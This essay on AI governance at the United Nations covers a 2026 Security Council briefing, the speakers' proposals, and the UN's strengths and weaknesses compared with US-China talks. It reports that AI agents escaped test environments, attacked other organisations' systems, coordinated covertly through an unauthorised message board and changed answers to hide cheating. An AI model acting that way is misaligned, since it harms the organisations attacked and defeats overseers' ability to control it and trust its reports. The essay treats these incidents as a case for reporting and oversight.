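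At the end of 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security, which only those four of the UN Security Council's 15 members signed. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* welcomed the statement.

France then used its month as president of the Security Council to call a meeting on 23 September 2026, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it puts expert knowledge of hacking, biology and chemistry within reach of more people. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) gives this account, and adds that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate that month mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

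### What the experts and companies proposed

Bengio, who spoke first, said that agents from leading companies had escaped from their test environments, attacked other organisations' computers and changed their answers to hide cheating. He said independent experts had confirmed this behaviour, though he admitted that many people suspect such warnings are advertising. He also said that the companies can slow down, and dismissed their excuse that they would if competition allowed it.

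He named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power as the three main threats. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", as Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported. He asked for common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, a way to verify commitments, and an alert system for incidents.

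The ban would add little to existing law, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means. It could still be useful as a first agreement between governments that don't trust each other. The common tests would matter far more but would require companies and governments to reveal more.

Altman said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He wanted common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and the operators of power grids and similar systems to share information about new threats. He also said that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions.

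Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim of OpenAI's agents in July, took a different view of the danger. He worried most about the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning the gap between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everybody else. He wanted developers to publish full records of what their agents do, and he recommended open-source tools. He thought frightening stories about AI were a bad guide to policy.

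All four speakers wanted better reporting of incidents, even though Altman and Amodei sell closed models and Delangue's business depends on open ones. They differed over who should see the details. Altman's secure channels would keep information about weaknesses among trusted people, while Delangue would let any researcher study an agent's behaviour. Publishing a full record of an attack can help defenders recognise similar attacks, but it can also show criminals how to carry them out. A sensible system would probably delay publication until the affected companies had repaired their software.

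### What governments said

Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He insisted that international dialogue on AI, in the Council and elsewhere, must not turn into global governance. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that the United States presented itself as the leader in the field and rejected any move towards international controls.

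China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity". He said that every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. He argued that exclusive groups that force countries to take sides would slow progress and divide technical standards until systems no longer worked together. Yicai reports that he also asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and for firm action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. On military AI, he wanted caution and a guarantee that humans make the final decision.

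Fu's remarks about terrorists overlap a good deal with Bessent's proposals for bilateral talks. But Fu made them in a speech that mainly criticized American technology policy, and Kratsios focused on opposing a global regulator that no one in the chamber had the means to create. In front of other governments, each country had more reason to defend its general position than to look for agreement. Bessent and He Lifeng had discussed an alert system for incidents three days earlier, a few streets away.

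The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked governments to write common rules within the UN. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that the benefits of AI depended on regulation. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each country to choose its own controls. On that point Russia was closer to the United States than to China, which is a reason to doubt that the Council will produce binding rules soon.

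The meeting was a briefing, where members make speeches but do not normally vote, and it did not oblige any company or government to do anything. It let Bengio and the companies address foreign ministers, and it put the danger of losing control of AI on the record as a security problem.

### States without frontier developers

Pakistan's foreign minister said the priority was to keep human judgment and control over AI, and that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as a barely disguised criticism of American chip export controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Pakistan is also a founding member of WAICO, so Beijing had reason to be pleased with the speech.

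Many developing countries would raise this objection even without China, because they remember how suppliers used the danger of nuclear weapons to restrict exports of other technology. Pakistan is an uncomfortable example, because its own nuclear weapons scientist, A.Q. Khan, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. That history explains both why Pakistani officials resent such restrictions and why supplier countries want them.

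Some safety measures have to deny some people technology. If a model can break into banks' computer systems, a limit on publishing its weights will keep it from a hospital in Lahore as well as from a criminal gang. It would be fairer to base the limit on what the model can do than on where the user lives, and to give something useful to those who lose access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing let organisations in 15 countries use Claude Mythos to repair their software. A larger scheme could scan the systems of hospitals and power companies in other countries and send them the repairs without giving them the model. Those countries would still depend on the goodwill of the model's owner, but they would be safer than if they got nothing in return for the limit.

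Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued instead that the Council should prepare a common defence before a collapse happens, because any technology that affects war, sovereignty and stability falls within its responsibilities. He warned against too much regulation as well as too little. Liberia fears that powerful countries will act too late, and Pakistan fears that they will use safety to hold others back, but both want a say in what those countries decide.

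### Why the UN might be the right place

The simplest reason to involve the UN is that AI accidents spread beyond the two countries that build most of the leading models. In 2026 OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government service and a German website. According to The News International, Australia's government heard about the intrusion only months later. A reporting system open to every UN member could have warned it, but a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have.

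Rules also work better when the countries that have to apply them think they are fair. A developer can rent a data centre in almost any country with enough electricity, and people can download an open-weight model anywhere. If the United States and China agreed to restrict an activity, they would need Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states to restrict it too. Those governments are more likely to cooperate with a rule they have helped to write. They can join other groups, such as WAICO and Pax Silica, if they don't like what the two powers offer.

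Bengio's third threat, the concentration of power, strengthens the case for the United Nations. If the United States and China negotiate alone, they have little reason to worry that they and their companies might become too powerful. Countries without frontier AI developers do have reason to worry about this, and they hold a large majority in the General Assembly.

Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu has the same vote as India, and many of the governments voting there do not answer to their own citizens. A sceptic could object that this is an odd way to represent people, and it is partly what American officials mean when they warn about authoritarian influence. The objection is a good argument against letting the Assembly write binding rules by majority vote, which nobody has given it the power to do, but a weaker one against listening to 193 governments before others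 make the rules.

### Why it might be the wrong place

The UN is slow. The Stimson Center observes that UN procedures date from the age of telegrams and that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. Governments took about eleven months to turn a promise in the Global Digital Compact into a resolution, then more than five months to appoint the panel. Over that time, companies released several generations of AI models.

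But the United States and China have been slow too. They held their first official talks in May 2024 and the next ones 28 months later. Once the UN panel was set up, it worked faster than its critics might have expected. In September it published a brief on the dangers of AI agents that described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated their July attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorised message board. The UN is slowest when governments have to agree on a text, but scientists can write such a brief in a few weeks because they don't need 193 governments to approve it.

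The Security Council veto matters less for frontier AI than for most subjects. A binding rule that the United States or China opposed would fail even without the veto, because their companies build the models and no one could force either country to comply. The veto does more damage when the two countries agree, because Russia could block a resolution they both wanted, perhaps to win concessions on an unrelated war.

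Expertise is a more serious problem. To judge whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need access to the model and secret knowledge about weapons, which American agencies have and a UN panel does not. Neither government would give an international body details of how it detects hacking. The UN has built expert organisations before, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can inspect nuclear plants because governments agreed to let it in. But that took years, and uranium is much easier to measure than what a model can do.

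The UN also cannot enforce rules against the United States and China, the countries that matter most here. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but each of the two can veto sanctions on itself. Supporters of using the UN can fairly reply that the bilateral agreements of 2026 have no enforcement either. If either government ignored the incident channel, the other could only complain or retaliate, which it can do without the UN.

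Some Americans object for a more basic reason. *Kratsios On AI*, a commentary on the 2025 speech from the Lexington Institute, a conservative think tank, praised Kratsios for making clear that the UN would never dictate American AI policy. On this view, a UN process would be wrong even if it were quick and expert, because Americans should make the rules for American companies. That position is coherent for domestic law, but it is less useful for deciding what the United States owes a country whose computers an American company's AI agent has broken into.

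### Dividing the work

The United States and China could settle the technical limits while the UN shares evidence and widens access, which would use each forum for what it does best. The Center on International Cooperation describes something similar already happening, with a narrow US-China deal and coalitions of like-minded countries alongside the UN's new processes. It says these efforts might eventually come together in the UN processes.

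Suppose American and Chinese experts agree that no company should publish the weights of a model that can break into a typical power company's network without human help. They would design the test and keep the sensitive parts secret, as they would in any forum. They would give the Scientific Panel a description of the danger, the general method and the results. The panel would check what it could and explain the limit to other governments. At the Global Dialogue, Kenya or Vietnam could ask why the threshold was so high or so low, and what their own power companies should do about models that people had already downloaded. UN agencies could help train the power companies' staff and distribute software fixes.

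The access half of this plan needs money. In February 2026 Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. A single American cloud company spends far more than that on data centres in a year. The International Telecommunication Union has also started a commission of about 44 people, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline. American companies evidently see some value in working through the UN, even if their government is wary of it.

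The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent for letting two rivals write the first draft. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical texts in August 1967, and other countries then won stronger promises on disarmament and on access to peaceful nuclear technology. Less than a year later, in June 1968, the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. But India thought the treaty unfair and refused to join, and many countries that did join still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promises.

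The same complaint could undermine a division of labour on AI. The two powers would get the limits they wanted immediately, while other countries waited for training and computers that depended on voluntary donations. Pakistan would have grounds to say that safety had become a way of denying technology. The powers could avoid some of this by providing the help alongside the limits, so that a country received repairs and trained staff before it had to enforce anything.

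The plan's purely American and Chinese group would also leave out countries with useful experience. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so it would make sense to invite British and other experts to help design the tests.

The United States would have to accept that other governments could discuss the limits in a UN meeting, and China would have to accept that the UN had not written them. Neither concession is very large, since American officials already attend the Dialogue and China has already agreed to bilateral talks, while repeating that the UN should be the main channel. The harder problem for now is that the two countries have not agreed on any technical limits for the UN to explain. The panel can continue without agreed limits, because its reports help governments decide what to buy or how to protect themselves.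 The Dialogue needs them more, because delegates will want something more definite to discuss in May 2027 than they had in Geneva.
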